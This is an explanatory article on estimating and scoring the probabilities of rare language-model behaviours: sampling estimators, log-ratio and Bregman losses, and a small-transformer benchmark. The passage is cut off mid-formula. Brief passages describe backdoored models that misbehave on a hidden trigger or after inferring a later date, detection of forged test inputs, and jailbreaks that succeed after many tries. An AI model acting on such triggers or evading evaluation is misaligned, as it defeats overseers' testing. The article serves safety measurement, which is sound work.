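# Validating estimates of rare AI behaviours when the true probability cannot be observed

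## Probabilities too small to count

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a machine learning model shows a defined behaviour on a defined distribution of inputs, when the behaviour is so rare that ordinary testing would almost never find it. The behaviour might be a chatbot giving usable instructions for a poison, or a software agent deleting a production database. Statisticians have studied rare events in physics, finance and engineering for decades, and researchers have recently been adapting their methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Several estimators now exist, but they are hard to validate because measuring the true probability directly would take an impractical number of samples.

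Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the problem formally. Take a model $M$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over its inputs, and a yes-or-no property $C$ that returns 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The true probability is

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[C(M(x)) = 1],$$

and an estimator returns a guess $\hat{p}$ on a budget too small for counting.

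$C$ has to be something a computer can evaluate, but it can rely on another model's judgement. To formalise "the model writes buggy code", Wu and Hilton suggest asking GPT-4 whether the output contains bugs and setting $C = 1$ if the reply ends in yes. $p$ then describes the model together with its grader, the procedure that labels outputs. This matters when probabilities are tiny, because a grader that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 keeps the measured rate at roughly $10^{-4}$ or higher, however well the model behaves.

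### Where the chance comes from

Papers on the subject put the randomness in three different places, and a probability from one setting doesn't carry over to another.

Wu and Hilton randomise only the input. Their models run at temperature zero, always emitting the highest-scoring next token, so the same input gives the same output every time. Here $p$ is the probability that an input drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ leads to one particular token.

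Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, do the reverse by fixing one prompt and sampling the model's reply at random, so $p$ is the probability that a reply shows the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability of a query. The choice of setting can greatly change the results for a model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available chat model. When the model took its top-scoring token at each step, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

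Real use mixes both kinds of chance. A stream of $n$ queries arrives, query $i$ has its own elicitation probability $p_i$, and the model answers each query once. The expected number of bad replies is the sum of the $p_i$. The chance of at least one, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

The three settings can be treated mathematically as one. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this line of work, points out that if the randomness of the reply is treated as extra random bits attached to the input, the first formula covers everything. In practice, though, the distinction matters a good deal. Suppose the average elicitation probability across all traffic is $10^{-6}$. Every query might carry a one-in-a-million risk, or one query in a million might trigger the behaviour every time while the rest never do. The expected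 number of failures is the same, but a tester who samples one prompt a million times would see the behaviour about once on average in the first case and almost certainly never in the second. Real models seem to fall between these extremes. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a query could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to a day's traffic.

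### What counting costs

Naive sampling means drawing $n$ times, counting $k$ occurrences and reporting $\hat{p} = k/n$. If the draws are independent, the standard deviation of $\hat{p}$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error, which for small $p$ is very nearly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of hits, precision depends only on how many hits the tester collects. A relative error of 10% requires about a hundred hits, which takes a billion samples at $p = 10^{-7}$. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) give a looser rule of thumb in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, on the order of $10^6$ samples for an event with probability near $10^{-5}$. That yields about ten hits and a relative error of about 32%, which is enough to estimate the order of magnitude but not much more.

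Often the tester sees no hits at all. A clean record still carries some information. The chance of $n$ clean trials is $(1-p)^n$, and the largest $p$ that keeps this chance at 5% or more solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms, and using $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ and $\ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$, gives a 95% upper limit of

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}.$$

| True probability $p$ | Samples per expected hit | Samples for 10% relative error | Clean trials needed for a 95% upper limit of $p$ |
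|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 | 10 million | 300,000 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 10 million | 1 billion | 30 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 1 billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

A thousand clean tests support only the claim that $p$ is below 0.003, although the point estimate is zero. Researchers call it zero collapse when an estimator returns zero for an event that can happen. Naive sampling does this almost every time once $p$ is well below $1/n$. Wu and Hilton note that it then gives the same answer whether $p$ is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

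### Why such small numbers matter

Rare behaviours matter partly because deployed models handle so many queries. Evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues, while deployed models handle billions a day. Liu and colleagues cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, a volume at which a behaviour with $p = 10^{-6}$ would occur about 2,500 times daily. Attackers benefit from volume too. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) that fails in thousands of test attempts and then works around the millionth. Forecasts based on such rates should distinguish the expected number of failures from the chance of seeing any, since a million queries at $10^{-6}$ each give one expected failure but only a 63% chance of at least one.

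The other reason is that inputs change, which Hilton treats as the main motive for the whole subject. If a model misbehaves whenever an odd string of characters appears in its input, and the string appears in one test input in a hundred million, then $p$ is $10^{-8}$ on the test distribution. Once somebody learns the string and types it on purpose, the failure rate on that person's queries is 1. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes from documents in its input that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could forge newspapers with later dates, but a capable model might detect the inconsistencies.

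An audience member at the talk asked why a probability on the old inputs should be representative if the worry is a shift in inputs. Hilton conceded that any method that trains or tests on invented situations has the same difficulty. His partial answer is to choose a wide $\mathcal{D}$, randomising the details that testers can't forge convincingly, such as the name of the future president, so that at least some of the inputs would fool the model. The estimator then has to detect a small probability of catastrophe somewhere in that distribution.

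These two motives require different levels of accuracy. A forecast of daily failures needs $\hat{p}$ to be close to $p$, since a 100-fold overestimate turns 25 incidents into 2,500. The search for hidden triggers can tolerate much more error. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a model which deliberately misbehaves would do so far more often than a benign model could by accident, so even a crude estimate might distinguish the two.

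### Four families of estimator

**Importance sampling** draws from a different distribution, the proposal, under which the behaviour is common, and then corrects for having done so. Write $\pi(x)$ for the original probability of a sample, $g(x)$ for its probability under the proposal, and $c(x)$ for the 0-or-1 label. Then

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[c(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g}\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{g(x)}\, c(x)\right].$$

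A reply with probability $10^{-9}$ under the real model and $10^{-3}$ under the proposal counts as a millionth of a hit. The identity holds as long as the proposal can produce every sample showing the behaviour that the original model could produce. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whole completions by a small story-writing model, and other groups build proposals by steering a model's activations or altering its weights. The ratio of the two probabilities causes trouble for text because it is a product over tokens, so a discrepancy of only 1.1 at each of 200 tokens compounds to a factor of about 190 million. If the proposal rarely produces one important kind of failure, most runs will miss that part of $p$ and a few will greatly overestimate it. Under the ideal proposal, $g(x) = \pi(x)c(x)/p$, every sample has weight $p$ and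 a single draw gives the exact answer, but the formula contains $p$, the quantity being estimated.

**Multilevel splitting** climbs towards the event in stages. It needs a score $s(x)$ that measures how close a sample has come, and a ladder of thresholds $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K$, where passing $L_K$ is the event itself. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the product as

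$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr[s(x) \ge L_k \mid s(x) \ge L_{k-1}].$$

At each level, the splitting algorithm discards the samples that fall short, copies the survivors and perturbs the copies. If one sample in ten survives each level, a probability of $10^{-9}$ is the product of nine factors of 1/10. With 1,000 independent samples per level, or 9,000 in all, each factor has a relative error of about 9.5% and the product has a relative error of about 28%. Naive sampling would need about 12 billion samples for the same precision. In practice, splitting has a larger error than this because copies of the same survivor resemble each other. Splitting and importance sampling both date from the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). In language models, the hard part is finding a score to decide which samples survive. The perfect score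 would be the probability that a half-written reply will end in the behaviour, but Yang and colleagues observe that before the first token this is $p$, the probability being estimated. Liu and colleagues apply a method related to splitting to half-written replies, copying the promising ones and thinning out the rest while preserving the total probability weight. They prove that a poor choice of what counts as promising makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

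**Activation extrapolation** estimates the probability of a behaviour without searching for an example of it. It runs ordinary inputs, records the model's internal activations or output scores, fits a distribution to them and calculates the probability from the tail. The simplest version uses the gap between the score of the target token and the best score of any other token. If that gap averages $-12$ with a standard deviation of 2, the event lies six standard deviations from the mean, and a Gaussian curve puts its probability at about $10^{-9}$. But 65,000 samples will seldom reach much past four standard deviations, so they provide almost no evidence of whether the curve is accurate at six. Hilton reports that a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the scores described the tails badly. The method can still work where search is hopeless. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation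 in Language Models* gives the case of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the function's output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability.

**Tail extrapolation** uses queries whose elicitation probabilities are already known to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger set. Jones and colleagues define $Q(n)$ as the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Under fairly general conditions on the tail, $-\log(-\log Q(n))$ grows roughly linearly with $\log n$. They fit a line to the ten worst queries in the evaluation and extend it, so a thousand test queries can yield a forecast for a hundred thousand. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and its forecast depends heavily on those ten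 points. It also requires the elicitation probabilities as input, and obtaining them for rare behaviours may require one of the other estimators.

### Why nobody can simply check the answer

Suppose an estimator returns $\hat{p} = 3 \times 10^{-8}$. The obvious test is to compare it with a reference probability from a much larger sample. If the estimate is about right, a reference accurate to 10% takes some 3.3 billion runs. A team that can do that many runs should do them and report the count instead of using the estimator. Otherwise, it has no reference to compare the estimate with. Parulekar and Liu raise this objection to a scoring procedure that adjusts an estimator's outputs using known true probabilities, because in deployment those probabilities are unknown and are what the estimator is meant to find.

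Theorems don't solve this problem. Many of the sampling methods are unbiased, but this only means that their estimates would average to the true probability $p$ over endless repetitions. An estimator that returns zero in 999 runs out of 1,000 and $1000p$ in the remaining one is also unbiased, and a team that runs it once will almost certainly conclude that the behaviour never happens.

Every check therefore uses a case where the true probability can be known, and researchers infer from the result how accurate estimates are in the case of interest. They have done this in four ways.

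One way to validate an estimator is to test it on a smaller model. Wu and Hilton could run $2^{32}$ random inputs through transformers of one to four layers and count how often the behaviour occurred, because such models take very little compute. Relying on this test assumes that an estimator that does well on small models will also do well on one thousands of times larger, with behaviours more complicated than producing a single token.

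Another approach keeps the large model but tests the method at a smaller scale. The researcher picks behaviours common enough to count in 10,000 samples, or fits a forecast on 900 queries and tests it on 90,000. Applying the results to much rarer behaviours assumes that the same pattern continues through several more untested orders of magnitude.

A researcher can also plant the behaviour. If they train a model to misbehave exactly when a certain code appears, and the code appears in one input in a hundred million, they know without running the model that $p$ is $10^{-8}$, provided the training worked as intended. An estimator that is accurate on planted behaviour may still be inaccurate on behaviour that arose by itself in training, because the two may leave quite different traces for it to detect.

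The remaining option is for a developer to publish a forecast before release and then count how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The forecast might come from a deployment simulation, in which the new model regenerates replies in past conversations. This method comes closest to measuring what people care about, but the results come only after users have encountered the failures, and even months of traffic may contain too few cases of the rarest behaviours to show whether the forecast was right.

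## Scoring estimates that span many orders of magnitude

Each of these approaches produces estimates to compare with reference probabilities, and the evaluator must choose how to score the mismatches. This choice can determine which estimator looks best. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives a simulated example in which three forecasters predict a volatile asset value 100,000 times. The first knows the process that generates the values and always reports the correct expected value. The second always answers 5, and the third always answers 0.05. The third forecaster beats the first on average absolute error, with 0.96 against 0.97, and its average percentage error is about 18 times smaller. Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the outcome puts the second forecaster in first place.

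Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or telling them which quantity to report, such as the mean or the median, and using a score that rewards reporting it.

A team testing estimators of rare behaviour also has to fix the event, the input distribution and the compute budget beforehand. Changing the grader or the mix of inputs changes $p$, so estimators run under different definitions estimate different quantities. The compute budget is hard to equalise. Wu and Hilton allow each method roughly 65,000 model calls, few enough that naive sampling would almost always return zero on their targets. But their importance sampling methods need new calls for every target token, while one of their activation extrapolation methods reuses the same calls for all 256 targets. The splitting method of Parulekar and Liu takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as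 that extrapolation method, so a fair comparison should report running times alongside scores.

### Why squared error fails

Squared error, $(\hat{p} - p)^2$, is the most popular score in academic forecasting, according to Gneiting's survey of journals, but it's close to useless here. Suppose $p = 10^{-7}$ and an estimator returns $10^{-10}$. The squared error is about $10^{-14}$, which looks almost perfect. But over a billion queries, the estimate implies a 10% chance of any failure, when the expected number at the true probability is 100.

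An estimate of zero for a behaviour with $p = 10^{-7}$ has a squared error of $10^{-14}$, the same as an estimate that is 1% too high for a behaviour with $p = 10^{-5}$. An average over many behaviours therefore depends almost entirely on the most common ones, and an estimator could return zero for all the rest without visibly changing its score. The Brier score, which is squared error measured against yes-or-no outcomes, has a related problem. *The problem with the Brier score* describes simple cases in which the intuitively worse of two forecasts gets the better score, and recommends scores based on likelihood instead.

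### Scores that depend on the ratio

The obvious repair is to take logarithms first. Squared error in log space is

$$(\ln \hat{p} - \ln p)^2,$$

which depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the truth. A tenfold error costs $(\ln 10)^2 = 5.30$ in either direction, whether $p$ is $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$.

Wu and Hilton report this score but prefer the Itakura-Saito loss, which takes its name from a 1968 paper on telephony:

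$$D(p, \hat{p}) = \frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1.$$

This loss also depends only on the ratio $p/\hat{p}$, but it penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If the estimate is ten times too high, $p/\hat{p} = 0.1$ and the loss is $0.1 + 2.30 - 1 = 1.40$. If the estimate is ten times too low, $p/\hat{p} = 10$ and the loss is $10 - 2.30 - 1 = 6.70$. The gap widens quickly for larger errors because the loss grows roughly in proportion to the factor of underestimation, but only logarithmically with the factor of overestimation.

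Parulekar and Liu put several of these scores into one family, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a single target it is

$$B_\varepsilon(p, \hat{p}) = \int_p^{\hat{p}} (t - p)(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\, dt.$$

The integral adds up a penalty from the true value to the estimate. At each point $t$, the penalty is the distance from the true value multiplied by a factor that grows as $t$ approaches zero. For underestimates, the integral covers values closer to zero, where this factor is larger, and a larger asymmetry parameter $\alpha$ increases it further. The small positive shift $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite at zero.

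Parulekar and Liu score a whole benchmark by multiplying each target's loss by $p^{\alpha - 2 - \gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the rarity parameter, and averaging the results. Without this weight, and ignoring the shift, the loss for a given relative error is proportional to $p^{2-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, a tenfold error on a target with $p = 10^{-5}$ would count a hundred times as much as one on a target with $p = 10^{-9}$. With $\gamma = 0$, the weight cancels this effect. With $\gamma = 1$, a target ten times rarer counts ten times as much for the same relative error.

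Setting $\alpha = 0$ and dropping the shift and the weight gives half the squared error, and $\alpha = 2$ gives exactly the Itakura-Saito loss. The symmetric case is $\alpha = 1.5$. To see why, write an overestimate by a factor $m$ as $\int_1^m (u-1)u^{-\alpha}du$, after cancelling the scale. A change of variable turns the matching underestimate into $\int_1^m (u-1)u^{\alpha-3}du$, and the two are equal when $-\alpha = \alpha - 3$. Both then come to

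$$2\sqrt{m} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{m}} - 4,$$

or 2.96 for a tenfold error.

| Estimate | Squared error in log space | Itakura-Saito loss | Unshifted power loss, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times too high | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 2 times too low | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 times too high | 5.30 | 1.40 | 2.96 |
| 10 times too low | 5.30 | 6.70 | 2.96 |
| 1,000 times too high | 47.7 | 5.91 | 59.3 |
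| 1,000 times too low | 47.7 | 992 | 59.3 |

Scores can only be compared within a column. The Itakura-Saito column shows that a single bad underestimate can dominate an average, because underestimating one target by a factor of 1,000 adds as much loss as overestimating about 700 targets tenfold.

### What the score rewards when the answer is uncertain

Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura-Saito loss partly because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. Squared error in log space isn't one, and the difference can be large. Suppose the evidence leaves $p$ equally likely to be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. The expected Itakura-Saito loss is lowest at the mean, about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so ten million queries should produce about 50 failures on average. The expected squared error in log space is lowest at the midpoint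 of the logarithms, $10^{-7}$, which implies one failure.

Researchers tune algorithms to lower their scores, so a score that is lowest at an estimate of $10^{-7}$ leads them towards underestimates, even though an algorithm has no beliefs to misreport.

Gneiting gives the general result. Under mild conditions, a score rewards reporting the mean if and only if it has the Bregman form

$$\phi(p) - \phi(\hat{p}) - \phi'(\hat{p})(p - \hat{p})$$

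for some convex function $\phi$. Choosing $\phi(x) = -\ln x$ gives the Itakura-Saito loss. Financial econometricians regularly use the same case to score forecasts of variance, under the name QLIKE, as *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes.

Parulekar and Liu's loss has this form for a single target, but it is also weighted. They argue that the weight does no harm because it doesn't depend on $\hat{p}$, so reporting the true $p$ for every target still gives the best score. That is correct, but squared error in log space has the same property. The two losses differ only when $p$ is uncertain, and then the weight changes the best report. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0$, the best single report in the example above is $10^{-7}$ again. Gneiting warns that weighting a score changes which summary is the best report. Here, the mean is best only if $\alpha = 2 + \gamma$,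 which makes the weight equal to 1. A team that needs the expected number of failures should prefer that setting to the symmetric one.

### Estimates of exactly zero

Ratio-based scores fail when an estimate is exactly zero. Both the Itakura-Saito loss and squared error in log space are infinite at $\hat{p} = 0$ when $p$ is positive, so one zero estimate among 256 targets makes the average infinite.

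Wu and Hilton deal with this by transforming each method's outputs before scoring them:

$$x \mapsto a x^c + b.$$

On a log scale, $a x^c$ is a straight line with slope $c$, and adding the constant $b$ turns estimates of zero into positive ones. The values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are chosen to minimise the loss, separately for each method and input distribution. To guard against overfitting, each target is scored with values fitted to all the other targets. After fitting, a method that always returns zero becomes a constant guess. The best constant, which serves as a baseline for the other methods, scores between 2.49 and 2.62 on average, depending on the size of the model.

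Parulekar and Liu object to using true probabilities, which nobody has in deployment. Their objection applies even with one target left out, because the correction still comes from other targets whose probabilities are known. The fit can also hide serious errors. An estimator that is always 100 times too high has an Itakura-Saito loss of 3.62 on every target, but setting $a = 0.01$, $c = 1$ and $b = 0$ reduces this to zero. The fitted score therefore measures how much information the outputs carry about $p$ after correction. This may help researchers decide which method to develop further, but a team about to act on a raw estimate needs the raw error. A team could fit the correction on behaviours common enough to count and apply it to rarer ones, but that extrapolation would itself need testing.

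The shifted loss gives a zero estimate a large but finite penalty without changing the outputs. Parulekar and Liu still use the true probabilities to calculate the loss, set the weights and choose $\varepsilon$, but not to improve any estimate. The size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 3.5 \times 10^{-12}$, the value in their symmetric comparison, the loss for a zero is about 334 when $p = 10^{-7}$ and about 30 when $p = 10^{-9}$. Making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller raises the first loss to about 3,400. When they varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude, their main comparisons between methods that avoid zeros largely held, but the losses of methods prone to zeros fell steeply as $\varepsilon$ grew.

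*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) describes the same difficulty with human forecasters, who often answer 0% or 100%. Those answers have to be adjusted before a likelihood score can be used, and it is hard to justify one adjustment over another. For rare behaviours, it seems sensible to report the share of zero estimates separately, so readers can see how much of the average comes from the penalty for zeros.

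### Outcomes that arrive as counts

After release, or in a large test, the evidence is a count: $K$ occurrences in $N$ trials. The binomial negative log-likelihood scores a forecast by how improbable it makes that count:

$$-\ln\binom{N}{K} - K\ln\hat{p} - (N-K)\ln(1-\hat{p}).$$

Lower scores are better. The first term is the same for every forecast, so it doesn't affect comparisons. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses this score for its preregistered tests of OpenAI's forecasts.

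It penalises overestimates more than underestimates, the opposite of the Itakura-Saito loss. Suppose a behaviour occurs 100 times in a million conversations. A forecast ten times too high scores about 670 worse than a perfect one, while a forecast ten times too low scores about 140 worse, because a count of 100 is far less plausible when 1,000 occurrences are expected than when 10 are. Per occurrence, these penalties are 6.70 and 1.40, the same values the Itakura-Saito loss gives but with the directions swapped. For small probabilities, the excess over a perfect forecast's score is $N$ times the unweighted, unshifted power loss at $\alpha = 1$, which is on the other side of the symmetric point from the Itakura-Saito loss.

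The penalty also grows with the number of occurrences. A tenfold overestimate adds a penalty of 670 for a behaviour seen 100 times and 6.7 for one seen once. This is reasonable as a measure of evidence, since a single occurrence is weak evidence about the rate, but common behaviours then dominate the total. A team worried mainly about the rarest category should look at that category's score separately.

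The likelihood handles a count of zero without adjustment, since the cost is then roughly $N\hat{p}$. Ratios don't. Williams and colleagues also report how many times larger one rate is than the other, whichever is larger, and before dividing they replace every raw rate with a smoothed one:

$$\frac{K + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N + 1}.$$

This adjustment, known as Jeffreys smoothing, barely affects a count of 100, but it turns zero occurrences in 100,000 trials into a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, whether the true probability is $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-20}$. The smoothed value mostly reflects the sample size. If a forecast rests on zero occurrences in 100,000 trials and the later count is zero in a million, the smoothed rates are $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so the forecast appears to be wrong by a factor of ten even though the behaviour occurred in neither sample. If the samples were the same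 size, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast would appear perfect. Neither ratio is evidence about the forecast's accuracy at that scale, so a table of ratios should show the counts behind them.

### Choosing a score

The choice of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depends mainly on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. Parulekar and Liu suggest $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0$ for benchmarking methods without favouring either kind of error. They suggest $\alpha$ between 1.7 and 2.2 for overseeing an ordinary product, and $\alpha$ between 3 and 6 with $\gamma$ between 1 and 2 for auditing catastrophic risks. In their experiments, moving from $\alpha = 1.5$ to $\alpha = 2$ changed which estimator ranked first.

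A team can also choose $\alpha$ based on the consequences of errors, by deciding what size of error starts to matter and how much worse an underestimate of that size should be than an overestimate. At $\alpha = 2$, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is 4.8 times that for a tenfold overestimate, but for twofold errors the ratio is only 1.6. The ratio approaches 1 as the errors shrink, whatever the value of $\alpha$, so the team needs to state the smallest error to which its requirement applies.

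When $\alpha$ is above 2, the penalty for overestimation is capped. At $\alpha = 4$, with the weight applied at $\gamma = 0$ and the shift ignored, an estimator that assigns every behaviour a probability of 1 loses at most 1/6 per target, which is also the loss for reporting two-thirds of the true probability. An estimator could therefore do well in such an audit by always giving a very high estimate, so audits with these settings should include a constant, very high guess among the baselines.

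No choice of $\alpha$ helps if the loss doesn't measure what the team needs. Sometimes a team only needs the ranking, for example to decide which of twenty behaviours to fix first, and an estimator that is always 1,000 times too low still ranks them perfectly. The correlation between the logarithms of $\hat{p}$ and $p$ also ignores a constant factor, but it depends on the range of true probabilities in the test. Suppose the errors scatter by about a factor of three (a standard deviation of 0.5 in $\log_{10}\hat{p}$). If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a log scale from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, the correlation is about 0.92. If they cover a single order of magnitude, it falls to about 0.50 for the same estimator.

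Forecasting the number of incidents also requires estimates of the right size, which ratio-based losses measure. Reporting the average log error and its spread separately helps, because squared error combines them. Mean squared error in natural-log space is 5.30 if every estimate is ten times too high, and also if half are ten times too high and half ten times too low. One trustworthy reference would be enough to correct the first estimator, but multiplying all its estimates by one factor would not fix the second.

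An estimator may also return an interval. Its coverage is the fraction of intervals, across many targets, that contain the true probability, which should be about 90% for 90% confidence intervals. An estimator can have good point estimates and poor coverage. After zero hits, the usual interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate runs from zero to zero, so it misses any nonzero probability. Width matters too, because an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true probability.

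Gneiting's results include a score for a single limit that accounts for both the direction and the size of its error. For a 95% upper limit, the penalty can be 0.05 times the log distance from the truth when the limit is too high and 0.95 times that distance when it is too low. A limit ten times too low then gets 19 times the penalty of one ten times too high. An estimator can't improve its score by making every limit enormous, because the penalty also grows as a limit rises further above the truth.

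## Brute-force reference probabilities on small transformers

All of these scores require reference probabilities, and the most direct way to get them is to run a small model billions of times and count how often the behaviour occurs. Wu and Hilton built a benchmark this way in a paper accepted by the machine learning conference ICLR 2025. In 2026, Parulekar and Liu used the same reference probabilities to test a new estimator. They also rescored the older estimators without the fitted correction described above, and got nearly the opposite ranking to Wu and Hilton's.

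### The procedure

The benchmark uses three transformers (the architecture behind most language models) with one, two and four layers, which is tiny by current standards. The event is always that the model's top-scoring next token is one particular token, the target. For each model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, from a chosen distribution, run the model on each and record the top-scoring next token.
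2. Divide each token's count by $2^{32}$ to get its reference probability.
3. Pick 256 tokens at random from those with reference probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.
4. Give each estimator about $2^{16}$ model calls (65,536) per target and compare its answers with the references.

One run counts all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary, so it supplies hundreds of targets. Computing the reference probabilities for three models on eight input distributions took 24 runs and about 103 billion forward passes (a forward pass means applying the model once to one input).

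The inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long, and each token is drawn independently. One distribution produces hexadecimal strings and another produces English words in random order. A third fills in a template such as "A for American R for Return" and ends with a random letter and "for", so the model has to supply a word. For hexadecimal strings, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 tokens in the required range, so Wu and Hilton used them all.

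The budget of 65,536 samples is too small for naive sampling over most of the target range, but not at the top. The chance of at least one hit is 48% at $p = 10^{-5}$ and 6% at $10^{-6}$. The budgets are also only roughly equal. One importance sampling method makes 98,304 calls and discards the first third as a warm-up, and both such methods need gradients, which require extra computation.

Wu and Hilton took two steps to limit overfitting. They developed their methods on four of the distributions and finalised them before trying the other four. They also tuned the temperature, the main setting of the importance sampling methods, on 100 tokens that were more common than the test tokens, with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. A team working on a real model could tune it the same way, because counting behaviours that common takes little compute.

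### Searching for inputs

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes how often each token appears at each position. Write $\ell_t(x)$ for the model's score for target $t$ on input $x$. The gradient of this score gives a linear approximation of how much it would change if a different token stood at a given position. ITGIS averages these gradients over many inputs to get a value $s_i(v)$ for token $v$ at position $i$, then draws that position from

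$$g_i(v) \propto \pi_i(v)\exp\left(\frac{s_i(v)}{T}\right).$$

Lowering the temperature $T$ shifts the sampling away from the original distribution and concentrates it on the most helpful tokens. The gradients should be averaged over inputs from the new distribution, so the method alternates between sampling from that distribution and updating the scores that define it. It draws 256 batches of 256 inputs, with an update after each batch that gives recent batches more influence. The weight $\pi(x)/g(x)$ of each hit is easy to compute because both probabilities are products over positions.

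ITGIS can't represent interactions between tokens because it samples each token independently. Suppose the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens of the input match. ITGIS can favour one particular matching pair, but not matching pairs in general.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this by scoring the whole input:

$$g(x) \propto \pi(x)\exp\left(\frac{\ell_t(x)}{T}\right).$$

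MHIS cannot sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position at random, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to $g(x)$ in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. They run 32 parallel walks of 3,072 steps and discard the first 1,024 steps of each.

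The weights also require the constant that makes $g$ sum to 1, which MHIS estimates from the same samples. Substituting that estimate into the importance sampling formula gives

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_{\text{hits}} e^{-\ell_t(x_j)/T}}{\sum_{\text{all}} e^{-\ell_t(x_j)/T}}.$$

If every input on the walk were a hit, this would equal 1 whatever the true probability was. The temperature therefore has to be high enough for the walks to visit ordinary inputs as well as inputs that trigger the target. Wu and Hilton say that how they estimated the constant mattered little in practice, because most of the error came from other steps.

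Both methods have to find an input that produces the target, and they return exactly zero if they don't.

### Extrapolating from activations

Each of these models reduces its input to a vector of 512 numbers, which a fixed matrix then converts into a score for every token. The target token gets the highest score when this vector lies in a particular region of the space. The other methods estimate the probability that the vector lies in that region.

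Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the vectors for 65,536 ordinary inputs and whitens them, transforming them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. It finds the shortest whitened vector that would produce the target and splits every recorded vector into a component along that direction and a remainder. It then adds every component to every remainder, giving $65{,}536^2$, or about 4.3 billion, synthetic vectors. Its estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target. Because the vectors that produce the target form a convex region, the components that work with a given remainder form a single interval, so the method can count them from a sorted list without checking every pair.

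QLD is accurate only if the component and the remainder are independent, and whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Its efficiency gain depends on both parts contributing to the event, which Wu and Hilton illustrate with two Gaussian variables. If the event depends on one variable alone, QLD needs about $1/p$ samples, the same as naive sampling. If it depends equally on both, QLD needs about $1/\sqrt{p}$, and if one counts twice as much as the other, it needs about $p^{-5/9}$. For $p = 10^{-9}$, these are about a billion, 32,000 and 100,000 samples, respectively.

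When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its performance improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. They blame the independence assumption, since an uneven split would stop mattering with enough samples. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a thesis that covers the same benchmark, Wu (2025) reports that two alternatives did no better. Modelling one of the two parts as Gaussian made the estimates worse. Tracking the mean and covariance of the activations from layer to layer also worked poorly, because the real activations were highly non-Gaussian.

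Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simple Gaussian method described earlier, but in the benchmark it doesn't use the tail probability directly. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the gap in scores, it returns

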